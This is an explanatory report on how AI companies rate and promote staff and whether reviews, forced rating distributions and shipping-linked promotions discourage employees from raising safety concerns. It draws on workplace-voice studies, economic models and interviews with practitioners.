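# Performance Reviews and Safety Dissent in AI Labs

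## How AI labs rate and promote staff, and what safety dissent is

A performance review is a company's regular assessment of each employee's work. At most large technology companies, it ends in a rating that influences pay, promotion and sometimes dismissal. The companies that build the most capable AI systems also review their staff, including the people who test those systems for danger. A tester may have to tell a manager that a model is not ready for release, and the same manager may propose the tester's rating a few months later.

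That might keep people quiet. But a review could also bring to light warnings that nobody acted on at the time, because it is one of the few occasions when a company asks, in writing, what each person did all year.

Safety dissent means telling those in charge that a system, test or launch is unsafe, or refusing or delaying approval for that reason. For example, an engineer might write to the head of a launch that the new product can delete customers' files and should wait. A tester also dissents when her finding that a model still gives dangerous instructions delays its release by two weeks, even if she thinks she is just doing her job. So does a researcher who reports to the board of directors that executives have overstated how much a model was tested. Complaints about pay or workload are not safety dissent.

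### One review cycle, in order

Few companies publish their review calendar, but GitLab, which is a software company and not an AI lab, does. The dates in its *Talent Assessment* give a fair idea of the usual order of steps. Google has described parts of its process, and the two accounts together cover most of the steps.

The year begins with setting goals. At Google, employees and managers agree on expectations and then hold check-ins through the year. The wording of a goal affects how work is judged. If the tester's goal was to help ship a model by June, the two-week delay counts against her before anyone has formed an opinion of it, but the same delay is evidence of success if her goal was to find serious faults before release.

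Next, employees write a self-review of their work. GitLab's staff had from January 12 to 23 to do this in 2026. Their colleagues also give feedback. At Google, the manager requests it from people at various levels and in various roles, according to Taro, a career-advice site for engineers. Taro advises employees to tell their manager who can speak to their work. The colleagues who give feedback on the tester may well include the product team that had to wait for her.

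The manager then proposes a rating (January 26 to 30 at GitLab) and takes it to calibration, the meeting where managers compare and adjust their proposed ratings before they become final. GitLab set aside four weeks for this, longer than for any other step. Google calibrates each level of engineer separately. According to Taro, the manager sits on the committee and summarises the peer feedback, and the committee never sees the original comments. The committee therefore learns about the delayed release mostly from what one manager chooses to tell it.

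Promotion may follow from the same meetings or have its own process. Google decides promotions twice a year but gives ratings only once, and Taro describes the two processes as deliberately separate. Ryan noted in *Google rethinks employee reviews and promotions process* that in 2022 management took over most of the promotion decision, which had belonged to a group of managers and peers. An engineer who has fallen out with her own management chain probably had a better chance of promotion under the old system.

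Pay decisions come near the end of the review cycle. GitLab held its annual pay review in March and scheduled managers' conversations with their staff for late April, more than three months after the self-reviews. Employees with low ratings may face a performance improvement plan, a formal period in which they must meet set targets or risk dismissal. At Google in 2022, managers had to hold a "support check-in" with an employee before giving either of the two lowest ratings, and a performance plan was the next step if that did not help, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Could Put Over 10,000 On Notice With Its New Rating System*. Managers also had to conduct a minimum number of these check-ins.

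### Forced distribution

A minimum like that is similar to forced distribution but milder. Forced distribution is a rule that fixes what share of staff may or must receive each rating. If only 22% of staff may have one of the top two ratings, a group of 50 people has 11 places. If their managers nominate 14 people, someone has to choose three to drop. The rule doesn't single out people who held up a launch, but the people choosing know most of the candidates only slightly, and an engineer whom another manager remembers as an obstacle is easy to drop. This is inferred from how the meeting works and is not a measured effect.

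The same rule also lowers the ratings of people who never objected to anything. In September 2026, for example, the US government's personnel office capped high ratings at 40% of federal employees and called the limit "a ceiling, not a target", according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026). Heckman (2026), in *‘A rushed and complicated system.’*, described managers playing a numbers game and a risk of pitting teammates against each other. A whistleblower at the immigration agency USCIS alleges that the agency imposed a forced distribution the year before, when federal rules still banned the practice. Wagner (2026), in *‘It’s The Price is Right’*, reported that the agency artificially deflated ratings as a result.

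### What four AI companies do now

Google is the best documented of the four, partly because its staff have been arguing with it in public. Its system, Googler Reviews and Development (GRAD), dates from May 2022 and has five ratings: Not Enough Impact, Moderate Impact, Significant Impact, Outstanding Impact and Transformative Impact. Most staff get Significant. HR Grapevine's *Google boosts comp for top performers* (2025) explains that the rating determines a multiplier for each person's bonus and equity. In a 2025 memo, John Casey, Google's head of compensation, announced that more people could get Outstanding from 2026. Slightly smaller multipliers for Significant and Moderate would help pay for this, widening the pay gap between those ratings and the top ones.

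Google and the Alphabet Workers Union disagree about whether the company forces ratings into a set distribution. The union's *Googlers for Job Security* (2026) says that each rating can go only to a set percentage of workers. More than 4,500 employees signed the union's petition, which demands an end to such quotas. KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) reports that when the petition was delivered in July 2026, an engineer described GRAD as a bell-curve-style system. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* reports that Google denies forcing particular distributions and says it assesses people individually. Yet Casey's memo refers to the "ratings distribution guidance we give to leaders", and in 2022 The Information reported that Google had asked managers to put 6% of employees, roughly 10,000 people, in the low group, up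 from the 2% expected under the previous system. The union and Google could both be right, because guidance becomes a quota only if managers are made to follow it, and Google has not explained what happens to a manager who departs from it.

OpenAI's practice is less clear. In *Inside OpenAI* (Ojstersek, 2026), Sulman Choudhry, who heads engineering for ChatGPT, described performance review there as continuous. Managers give feedback in regular one-on-one meetings, compare notes in small calibration sessions (on everyone who joined in the past 90 days, for instance) and can promote someone at any time of year. Formal review cycles are sometimes cancelled or become a formality. But a 2025 OpenAI job advertisement, reposted by The Rundown AI, asked for someone to run a "cyclical performance evaluation process". The most likely explanation is that a company-wide cycle exists and ChatGPT's engineers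 rely on it less than other staff do. According to StaffEng's *A look inside an engineering team @OpenAI with Dylan Vassallo*, OpenAI also has written descriptions of its job levels, review software called Lattice, and an AI assistant that helps engineers draft reviews. OpenAI's rating scale, any limits on how many people can receive each rating, and the link between ratings and stock grants are not public.

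The main public evidence about how Anthropic rates and promotes staff is its job advertisements. In August 2025 it advertised for a *Performance Programs Lead* to build performance systems "from the ground up", which suggests the programme was new. By mid-2026 it had twice-yearly review cycles, shorter "performance pulses" and a promotion process, according to its advertisement for a *Performance and Talent Program Manager*. That advertisement lists calibration and "rating constructs" among the things the new hire would revise. Anthropic's pay includes equity and may include incentive pay, but the company has not published its rating scale, the distribution of ratings or how ratings affect pay.

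xAI, Elon Musk's company, may have a formal review cycle, but no public description of one has come to light. What reporters have described is more abrupt. In September 2025 it called data annotation staff, who label material for training its Grok model, into one-on-one meetings about their responsibilities and projects. It laid off at least 500 people shortly afterwards, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*. The following year executives from SpaceX and Tesla, two other Musk companies, audited xAI and dismissed staff over weak results. That comes from Financial Times reporting summarised in Particle.news' *Musk Begins xAI Rebuild After Founder Exodus and Coding Shortfalls*. Musk was at least clear about what he rewards. "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," he told employees in a meeting covered in Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s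 Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

### How a review could suppress dissent, or surface it

Performance reviews can affect safety dissent most directly when a manager lowers a rating, blocks a promotion or starts an improvement plan because an employee raised a concern. This is retaliation, which covers any harm to someone's job, pay, rating or prospects for that reason.

A safety tester can go without credit even if nobody bears her ill will. If she spends six weeks showing that a model is unsafe and the release slips, her main result at review time is a delay, while her colleagues can list what they shipped. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, described the company as having a strong bias for action and promoting people for their ideas, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*. How a dissenter fares under that standard depends on whether the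 company counts advice to wait as a good idea.

A chilling effect is a drop in people's willingness to speak because they believe they will be punished for it, and it can occur even in a company that has never punished anyone. It is plausible at OpenAI because employees have a lot of money at stake, with stock pay averaging $1.5 million per person (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). OpenAI's management seems to think that fear of losing stock makes people cautious. In December 2025 it dropped the rule that new staff must stay six months before any of their equity vests, and an executive told staff that the aim was to encourage risk-taking (Bloomberg, 2025, *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says*). She probably did not have objections to launches in mind, but employees considering an objection would have the same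 worry about forfeiting stock.

Selection works more slowly. If people who object get slightly worse ratings, or tire of objecting, more of them leave and fewer get promoted. After some years, the managers doing the rating are mostly people who never delayed anything. Reviews are meant to select people. Anthropic's advertisement describes performance data that will inform succession and decisions about where to deploy people. The same process could equally favour careful people if they received better ratings.

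A company can give credit for raising well-founded concerns by making it part of what a role requires, so that the tester's six weeks count as an achievement. Adding a criterion is not hard. Two non-technical Google employees said the company had told them their use of AI tools would count in GRAD, according to People Matters, and some teams have put expectations about AI use into formal role profiles.

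A review can also record in writing what an employee warned of, when, and how the manager replied. This record could later show that a warning came before an accident or a bad rating, but only if managers write things down. The Information reported in 2023 that when Google moved to quarterly conversations with written summaries, some managers delivered the summaries late or wrote a single sentence. If OpenAI cancels a formal review cycle, it presumably loses some of these records too. A manager who wants an engineer gone can also use a note that she "repeatedly challenged the launch plan" as easily as she can.

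### What would count as evidence

Suppose an engineer objects to a launch in March, gets a worse rating the following January, and believes the objection was the reason. Her belief is weak evidence of a penalty, since she was not in the calibration meeting and does not know what her manager argued there. It is much better evidence that staff fear a penalty, because that fear consists of such beliefs, and colleagues who hear her story may keep quiet whether or not the objection affected her rating.

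Documents can confirm the separate fact that her rating fell after the objection, but other explanations remain possible. When Google introduced GRAD, it expected the share of staff in the top two ratings to fall from 27% to 22%, according to TechRadar's *Google is overhauling its employee performance systems*. With the same workforce, at least 5 of every 27 people in those ratings, nearly one in five, would have to drop out of them that year even if nobody's work or behaviour had changed. Some of them had surely raised a concern in the months before.

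A stronger finding is that she got a lower rating than colleagues who did not object but were at the same level, had similar earlier ratings and similar work, and were under the same manager and the same limits. This comparison removes the effect of a quota, which applies to everyone in the group, but people who object may still differ from those who don't in ways that a rating history misses. If they tend to be the stronger engineers, their ratings can look ordinary and still be lower than they would have been had they not objected. Showing that reviews bring concerns to management's attention also requires comparing what the reviews recorded with what management already knew, because managers may have heard a concern months before it appeared in a review.

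Only the companies have the data for such comparisons, and none of the four publishes it. A company that analyzed it would also have to include people who had left. If the engineers who fared worst after objecting resigned before the next review cycle, the ratings of those who stayed would show little sign of a penalty.

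## Workplace studies of speaking up and later ratings, pay and promotion

Researchers have made rough versions of this comparison in other kinds of work. They call what the tester does "voice", meaning speaking up at work with ideas, problems or disagreement. Since at least 2001, they have studied whether people who speak up more get different ratings, raises and promotions. Their subjects include restaurant managers, office workers, military cadets and students playing managers, so applying the results to an AI lab takes some guesswork.

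### Promotive and prohibitive voice

Promotive voice means proposing an improvement, while prohibitive voice means warning of something harmful or trying to stop it. MacMillan and colleagues (2020) describe the first as a bid for gains and the second as an attempt to prevent losses, and add that a listener can take either as a challenge.

Safety dissent is mostly prohibitive, because its purpose is to stop or delay something that could do harm. A bare refusal to sign off is entirely prohibitive. An engineer who warns that a new product can delete customers' files is also trying to prevent a loss. If she adds a fix that would let the product ship a week later, part of her message becomes promotive, and the head of the launch will probably find it easier to hear. But she may not have a fix. A few days of testing can show that a model gives dangerous instructions, and finding out how to stop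 it may still take months.

### Raises and promotions

In *What do proactive people do?*, Seibert, Kraimer and Crant (2001) studied 180 full-time employees and their supervisors over two years to learn why people with a proactive personality, who tend to take the initiative, do better in their careers. They measured four things such people might do more of: innovating, learning how the company's politics work, managing their own careers, and speaking up. The first three were associated with faster salary growth and more promotions. Speaking up was associated with slower progress, and proactive people did not speak up more than others.

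Although the study covered two years, it can't show whether employees spoke up before or after they missed raises and promotions. The researchers measured personality at the start and voice only at the end, and they counted raises and promotions from the previous two years. An employee whose boss passed her over in the first year, and who began complaining in the second, would produce the same negative result as an employee whose boss punished her for complaining.

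They also estimated the effects of all four behaviours together, so the result for voice compares people who were about equally innovative. If an engineer's objection led to a better product, some of her reward may have been attributed to innovation, which would make voice look worse for her career than it was overall.

### Managers' ratings

Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, divided voice differently, into challenging voice, which tries to change accepted policies or practices, and supportive voice, which defends them. He ran one field study and two experiments. The Institute for Public Relations describes all three in *Topic: Upward Communication*.

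The field study covered 281 store managers, each from a different restaurant, and their supervisors. Managers who spoke up supportively got better performance ratings, and those who challenged were more likely to get poor ones. In the first experiment, 45 MBA students and working professionals played the manager and read about an employee who had spoken up. They considered challengers less loyal, more threatening and worse at their jobs than supporters, and were less willing to adopt their ideas. In the second experiment, 51 teams of four undergraduates had to agree on a supply strategy for a small bookstore chain's new music department. Team members who challenged again got lower ratings, and their leaders adopted fewer of their suggestions.

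The experiment with 45 people is small, but its participants knew the employee only from the material in front of them. A history of poor work or an old quarrel therefore cannot explain the low ratings, as it could in the restaurant study. Both experiments, however, compare people who challenged the existing way of doing things with people who defended it, and managers presumably like defenders better than people who say nothing. An engineer deciding whether to object needs to know the penalty for challenging compared with keeping quiet, which could be a good deal smaller.

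Burris's categories also fit safety dissent awkwardly. Suppose a lab has a written rule against releasing models with a certain kind of known fault. A tester who insists on the rule is defending an accepted policy, so her voice is supportive by Burris's definition, but her manager, who wants to launch the model, may not see it as supportive.

The broadest evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and LePine, 2017), which pooled the results of earlier studies. For constructive voice overall, people who spoke up more performed moderately better, but the link was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for how well they did their core tasks. People who speak up seem to be better at their jobs to begin with, so a study that ignores this will overstate the rewards of speaking up. When the two kinds of voice were analyzed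 separately, promotive voice was associated with better job performance and prohibitive voice with worse.

Of the findings in this literature, that last one bears most directly on safety dissent, but it is easy to overinterpret. "Performance" in this field often means a supervisor's rating, so managers may be marking people down for bringing bad news. But people who are struggling may also have more to complain about, or raising problems may take time away from the work a manager counts. We can't tell from a correlation which of these is happening. Studies that measure how often someone warns of problems also don't show how often the warnings were right, and a manager who gives a low rating to someone whose alarms are usually false may be judging that person's work fairly.

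Even how much an employee speaks up is hard to measure, because employees and their managers can disagree about it. Burris, Detert and Romney examined such disagreements in *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (2013) and related them to ratings and dismissals. For example, an engineer may be sure that she warned her manager twice, while he remembers one vague remark at the end of a meeting. If the researcher asks only the manager, his irritation can affect both his rating of her and his account of how much she spoke up.

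### When speaking up helps

Some studies have found that people who speak up get better ratings. Burris and colleagues (2022) describe two schools of thought. In one, supervisors reward employees who make an effort beyond their job description. In the other, speaking up threatens managers, who then retaliate through evaluations and career decisions. Both probably happen, and researchers have tried to find out when each one does.

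How an employee speaks up can affect how her performance is rated. In three laboratory studies published in 2012, Steven Whiting and colleagues varied the speaker's expertise and trustworthiness, whether she recommended a solution, and whether she put her point positively or negatively. They also varied how early she raised it and whether the organisation's norms favoured speaking up. The speaker, the message and the setting each made some difference to participants' ratings of her performance, mostly because participants liked her more or found her remark more constructive. *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, published by SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, lists similar factors, including credibility, status and tone.

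A safety tester's expertise works in her favor, but other conditions work against her. She often has to speak late because she can't test a finished model until it is built, and by then the company may have announced a launch date. The solution she offers may be to delay the launch. She can choose friendlier wording, but if she softens a warning too much, her manager may miss it.

Speaking up can also raise a person's status among colleagues, depending on who speaks and what they say. In 2019, Weiss and Morrison linked speaking up to higher social status, apparently because colleagues saw people who did it as both capable and concerned for the group. In 2018, Elizabeth McClean and colleagues found a narrower benefit in a study of military cadets and a follow-up experiment. Men who suggested improvements (promotive voice) gained status and were more likely to emerge as leaders. Women who did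 the same gained little, and pointing out problems (prohibitive voice) brought no such advantage. On that evidence, a woman who reports a fault in a model has little status to gain. Status could influence ratings at a company like Google, where peers contribute feedback.

A good relationship with the manager offers less protection than one might expect. University of Notre Dame researchers found that employees who were close to their leaders did not raise more concerns, and that those leaders were not more receptive, though the researchers had predicted both (*Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships*). An engineer with a friendly manager may have more to lose by speaking up.

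Speaking up can help the organisation but still be bad for the person who does it. In *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) found that units did better when employees took their concerns to the unit's leader, and worse when they took them to co-workers. If engineers believe that telling the leader will hurt their rating, they have a reason to complain to one another instead, which is less useful to the unit.

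### What employees expect to happen

An engineer has to decide whether to object before she knows how it will affect her career. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, asked 40 full-time employees from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university about such decisions. Most worked in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up at work.

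Twelve people said they kept quiet because they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 11 because they feared damaging relationships they depended on, and ten because they thought speaking up would change nothing. Nine mentioned fear for their job or promotion. One consultant said she worried about becoming an outcast, not about missing a promotion. But a research engineer told Milliken and colleagues that the rewards at his company plainly went to people who didn't argue with the plan.

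These figures come from a small group of people whom interviewers asked specifically about times they had kept quiet. Most had done so at some point, but the figures give little information about how often. The most common issues they kept to themselves were an incompetent colleague or boss, faulty processes, and pay, and eight people mentioned ethics or fairness. These issues are different from a dangerous product.

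Milliken and colleagues used the interviews to develop a theory, which they call speculative, of how being labeled a troublemaker can damage someone's career. In this theory, coworkers interpret whatever she does next as making trouble, even asking a question in a meeting. They tell her less and cooperate less, and eventually she gets less done. A dissenter's low rating may therefore describe her year accurately. If her output fell because the product team stopped answering her messages, an auditor who compares her rating with her output will see nothing wrong.

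Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to be careful from their own experience, and others from watching what happened to someone else. A single case in an AI lab could have a chilling effect in the same way.

Some of the caution comes from beliefs that people bring with them to a job. In 2011, James Detert and Amy Edmondson found that such beliefs helped explain why people kept quiet at work. People assume, for example, that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they must not go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up harms careers. They also expect a manager who helped create a process to take criticism of it personally. A new engineer may therefore arrive at a lab having already learned not to object, and the lab's good record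 would not reassure her until she had seen it for herself.

NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Morrison, See and Pan, one of healthcare workers and one of workers across many industries. They found that employees who feel powerless are more likely to keep quiet, but this tendency is weaker when their supervisor is open to hearing from them.

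The comparable idea for teams is psychological safety, the shared belief that speaking up will not lead to punishment. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people to study its causes and effects. Research that SIOP cites finds that employees who feel encouraged to speak up are more likely to do so. But psychological safety is a belief about the team, and the tester can trust everyone on her team and still have good reason to worry about her rating, because managers calibrate ratings among themselves and many of them have never worked with her.

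### Prendergast's model of "yes men"

A manager can end up penalising disagreement without any ill will. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how this can result from an honest attempt to reward hard work. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model.

A manager wants to know some number X, such as the share of a model's answers that are dangerous. An employee can investigate and arrive at an estimate S, which gets more accurate the harder she works. The manager has his own, less accurate estimate B. He cannot observe her effort directly, and nobody will ever learn the true value of X. He can check her estimate only against his own, so he pays her more the closer S is to B.

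This works well as long as she has no idea what B is. Both estimates scatter around the truth, so her best chance of getting close to his estimate is to investigate carefully and report what she finds.

Paying an employee for agreeing with her manager distorts her reports when she can find out what he thinks. Suppose her tests put the share of dangerous answers at 8%, and she knows he believes it is 2%. His opinion contains some information, so an honest employee would give it some weight. If her evidence deserves three times as much weight as his opinion, the best combined estimate is (3 × 8% + 1 × 2%) ÷ 4 = 6.5%. But because her pay depends on agreeing with him, she earns most by reporting 2%. If she has only a rough idea of his opinion, she does best by reporting a number between her own result and his likely view. If she then reports 5%, he cannot tell whether that is what she found or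 a compromise. She also gains from spending time working out what he thinks, which teaches the company nothing about the model.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay entirely to keep its employees honest, even though they then have less reason to work hard. He also found that employees' incentive to conform makes firms more likely to centralise decisions. That makes sense, since a manager who mostly hears his own opinion back gains less from asking.

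The assumption that nobody ever learns X fits launch decisions fairly well. If the company delays the launch and repairs the fault, the accident never happens and nobody can prove that it would have. If the company launches anyway, the harm may appear only after the review. In either case, the manager has to rate the tester before he knows whether she was right.

The manager can also compare an employee's estimate with her colleagues' estimates, in which case the employee benefits from finding out what they think too. Peer feedback could have a similar effect in a real review. If it does, a tester who is the only one who thinks a model is unsafe would do badly in both comparisons.

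*Why Yes Men* includes a reasonable objection to the model. In the model, a manager should hide his opinion until his staff have reported, because revealing it early destroys their incentive to investigate. Real managers surrounded by yes men tend to make their views plain instead. The post suggests that they do this because their own bosses judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. A manager about to defend his ratings in a calibration meeting might well prefer that his team not openly dispute his launch plan.

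Other economists have reached different results. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, proved that an optimal contract can make the worker both exert effort and report truthfully. This suggests that subjective judgement does not have to produce yes men, though an annual rating on a five-point scale is much cruder than the contracts in their proof. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, argue that people sometimes have a reason to disagree too much. If only the employee knows how good her information is, contradicting the boss can make her look talented. A commenter on *Why Yes Men* had worked in places where disagreeing with management was fashionable, and thought this was probably more common in engineering. None of these models can settle which incentive is stronger at a particular lab, which is an empirical question.

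### Forced distribution in the laboratory

Forced distribution might also turn colleagues into rivals and so discourage them from sharing what they know. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013) reports an experiment in which supervisors rated individual workers, whose bonuses depended on the ratings. Some supervisors could rate as they liked, while others had to give out a set spread of grades. The forced grades raised productivity by about 6% to 12%, although the gain was less clear among participants who had already worked without them. When workers had an easy way to sabotage each other, forced grades did more harm than good.

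Colleagues can do damage just by no longer helping each other. Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021), in *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration*, ran three experiments at a German university, each with 20 teams of three employees and a supervisor. In the first two, the employees put cards in order as fast as they could, and the supervisor divided 45 euros among them after each round. In half of the design, supervisors could divide the money freely, and in the other half they had to give one person 30 euros, another 15 and the third nothing. The forced split made employees about 13% faster when they worked alone but about 19% slower when they worked together.

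The third experiment is closer to an AI lab, because each employee knew something that the others needed. In one round, the team had to work out the population of Brazil. Everyone knew Germany's population. One employee knew how Brazil's population compared with Egypt's, another how Egypt's compared with Spain's, and the third how Spain's compared with Germany's. They could reach the answer only by combining these facts in a chatroom that the supervisor could not read.

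| | Supervisor divides the bonus freely | Forced split |
|---|---|---|
| Words written in the chatroom | 62.9 | 40.5 |
| Statements relevant to the task | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Average prediction error | 8.1% | 20.6% |

With the forced split, employees shared over a third fewer relevant statements, and their answers became much less accurate. Informal chat did not clearly drop. Employees also considered their bonuses less fair. The supervisor could not see the chat, so fear of what the supervisor would think of a message cannot explain why employees shared less. Loberg and colleagues suggest that people put less effort into helping when rewards are competitive and the supervisor can't see the help.

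Withholding a fact from a colleague is different from failing to warn a manager, but it can lead to that failure. Suppose one engineer knows that a safety filter is switched off for certain customers, and another has noticed strange output in those customers' accounts. Unless they share what they know, neither has a concern to raise. A field study by Pull and Glökler (2020) offers some support, as it suggests that forced distribution of ratings may make employees less cooperative.

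The effect may be weaker at an AI company, for three reasons. The participants were strangers who spent about two and a half hours together, with no reputation to protect and no reason to expect a favour in return. The forced split was also far more unequal than what supervisors chose when they were free to decide (in the third experiment, 70% of those bonuses were exactly equal shares), so the damage may have come from the inequality and not from the compulsion. Finally, every round left one employee in three with no bonus, whereas Google reportedly asked its managers in 2022 to place 6% of staff, or about one person in 17, in a low group.

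## Interviews with AI practitioners about promotion and shipping

Researchers have also asked people at technology companies what happens when they try to make a product fairer or safer. Most interviewees say their employers reward launches and rarely give credit for delaying one. The interviewees chose to take part, and the researchers didn't check their accounts against performance ratings.

### Work that reviews did not count

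The earliest of these interviews date from late 2019, when far fewer companies had staff for "responsible AI", a loose term for making AI systems fair, transparent and safe. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) spoke to 26 people who did this work at 19 organisations, and found many of the interviewees through other participants. Eleven were volunteers who did the work outside their official jobs. One interviewee said many volunteers struggled to fit it into their performance evaluations. Some had risked their careers to investigate models that were about to go into use, and in several cases the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had done such an investigation.

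People with official roles had trouble too. Employers most often measured them on work that brought in revenue. Those on product teams had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers, and some thought a misleading metric was worse than none. Under time pressure, people turned to goals they could reach soon and measure easily.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or on the advice of company lawyers, and four of those who took part refused to be recorded. This makes it hard to tell how representative the sample is, because people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, while those with the most to lose may have stayed away.

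The ethics workers interviewed mostly found product teams friendly, but they met resistance when their advice threatened a launch date, which leadership had often set with investors in mind. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of someone's launch. An intern called James had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong.

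Ali and colleagues conclude that people's promotions depend on meeting launch deadlines and improving metrics, so they take a risk by checking for ethical problems. The researchers inferred this from how the companies used metrics, and had no promotion records to test it against. They also found that companies reorganised teams constantly; one interviewee, James, had three bosses in three months. This probably matters at review time, because a new manager cannot vouch for a warning that an engineer gave months earlier.

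For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited participants through Twitter, message boards, a developer meetup and similar places. Only one interviewee worked for a Big Tech company at the time. Because the researchers sought out people with ethical concerns, the study cannot show how common such concerns are, but it describes in detail what happened to some of the people who raised them.

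One engineer raised concerns in two jobs and got very different responses. In one, he reported a possible fault in simulations of construction cranes. His colleagues were enthusiastic, and because there had been several well-known crane accidents, they investigated and found a data entry error. In the other, he objected to a feature that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He suggested flagging borderline cases for a further check. The client told him to just do it, and his manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him. He resigned. His personality can't be the whole explanation for the different responses. His employer in the crane case wanted to know about the fault, while the client in the insurance case didn't care.

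Threats like that are much blunter than a lower rating. Other participants mentioned needing the money, supporting a family, or being on a work visa and having to leave the country if they lost their job and couldn't quickly find another. Some found a friendly boss harder to confront, which fits the Notre Dame finding that closeness to a manager does not lead employees to raise more concerns.

### Promotions tied to shipping

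The newer *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) deals with promotion more directly. With funding from Google, the researchers interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly in the technology industry. Product managers coordinate the people building a product and set their priorities. A large Californian technology company passed the invitation to its employees and partners, and participants recommended others.

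An interviewee identified as Jae said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae described wanting a promotion but being unable to get one without shipping. Jae added that it would be a disaster for the company to block people from shipping and not tell them how to proceed.

If Jae is right, whoever blocks a launch also blocks colleagues' promotions. Suppose two engineers are relying on a product's launch for a promotion this spring. A tester delays the launch by two weeks over a safety concern, and it misses the cut-off for that round, so both engineers must wait for the next one. The tester's manager then asks them for feedback on her work. Even without ill will, they can hurt her review by accurately explaining why the launch slipped. The same delay in another month might not have affected anyone's promotion, so how much a concern annoys people can depend on the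 review calendar as well as on the danger.

That chain of events is an inference, and the remark about promotions comes from one person. Smith and colleagues do report that interviewees often saw a conflict between shipping and responsibility. They also surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. About 37% said a lack of incentives was a challenge in using generative AI responsibly, while 77% said it was unclear what "responsibility" looked like. The 37% figure is weak evidence about engineers who build frontier models, because only half of the respondents were product managers, many worked in manufacturing or retail, and people could qualify just by using a chatbot at work.

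The survey also asked about eight responsible AI practices. Respondents who reported clear incentives were more likely to have adopted six of them, including audits, bias testing and adversarial testing (attacking a model to find its faults). The link was not statistically significant for the other two, protecting data privacy and documenting models, which one person can do without much help. This fits the idea that people need a reward before they take on expensive safety work. But a company that cares about safety may both reward such work and pay for the testing, so the incentives may not be the cause.

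The largest single association was between written policies and adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.44. The study's abstract describes some practices as up to fourteen times more likely under the right conditions, but an odds ratio doesn't directly compare likelihoods. If 5% of respondents without a policy did such testing, this ratio would imply that about 43% of those with one did, which is less than nine times the share. Delaying a product was not one of the eight practices in the survey, although Smith and colleagues count it among the actions that need organisational support.

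### Has the picture changed?

Other recent surveys suggest that many people do speak up. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners in many countries, and 123 of them saw ethical issues in their employer's software. Only 61% of those 123 felt the company valued their opinions on these issues, and about a quarter could rarely or never intervene. But just 19% rarely or never told senior colleagues what they thought. Most of those who answered a further question said speaking to senior colleagues influenced the product at least some of the time.

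These results are more encouraging than the interviews, perhaps because the concerns were different. Participants often mentioned privacy and accessibility, and a company can add support for screen readers without cancelling a launch. Among the 22 people who said their employer put release deadlines first, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations. The group is small, but its situation is the closest to that of a tester in the weeks before a release. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports another survey, of 421 developers, in which more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, but we can't tell from their regret whether they objected at the time.

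*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies. More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Several describe leaders pushing back when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners said colleagues avoided the field because other work came with more resources.

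The 120 studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are not independent measurements of the same thing. Most rely on interviews, often with people who do this work and might be expected to think it deserves more money. Only two of the 161 ran controlled experiments.

The review also found improvement. Since 2023, researchers have more often met people with dedicated responsible AI jobs, and some practitioners' performance indicators now include good documentation of model evaluations. The volunteers of 2019 would probably have an easier time in performance reviews now. It makes sense that documentation became an indicator early, since a manager can see whether a document exists, while it is much harder to score whether someone was right to ask for a delay.

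### Holmström and Milgrom's model

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in their 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that when one task is easy to measure and another is not, strong rewards for the first draw effort away from the second.

Suppose an engineer builds features and also tests them for dangerous faults. Her manager can count the features, but he can't tell how well she tests, because a careful test that finds nothing looks like a careless one. On a fixed salary, she does some of each. If he pays a bonus for features, she spends more time on them and, because her energy is limited, less on testing. In the extreme case, where an hour of either task is equally tiring and she cares only about pay and tiredness, even a tiny bonus will move all her time to features.

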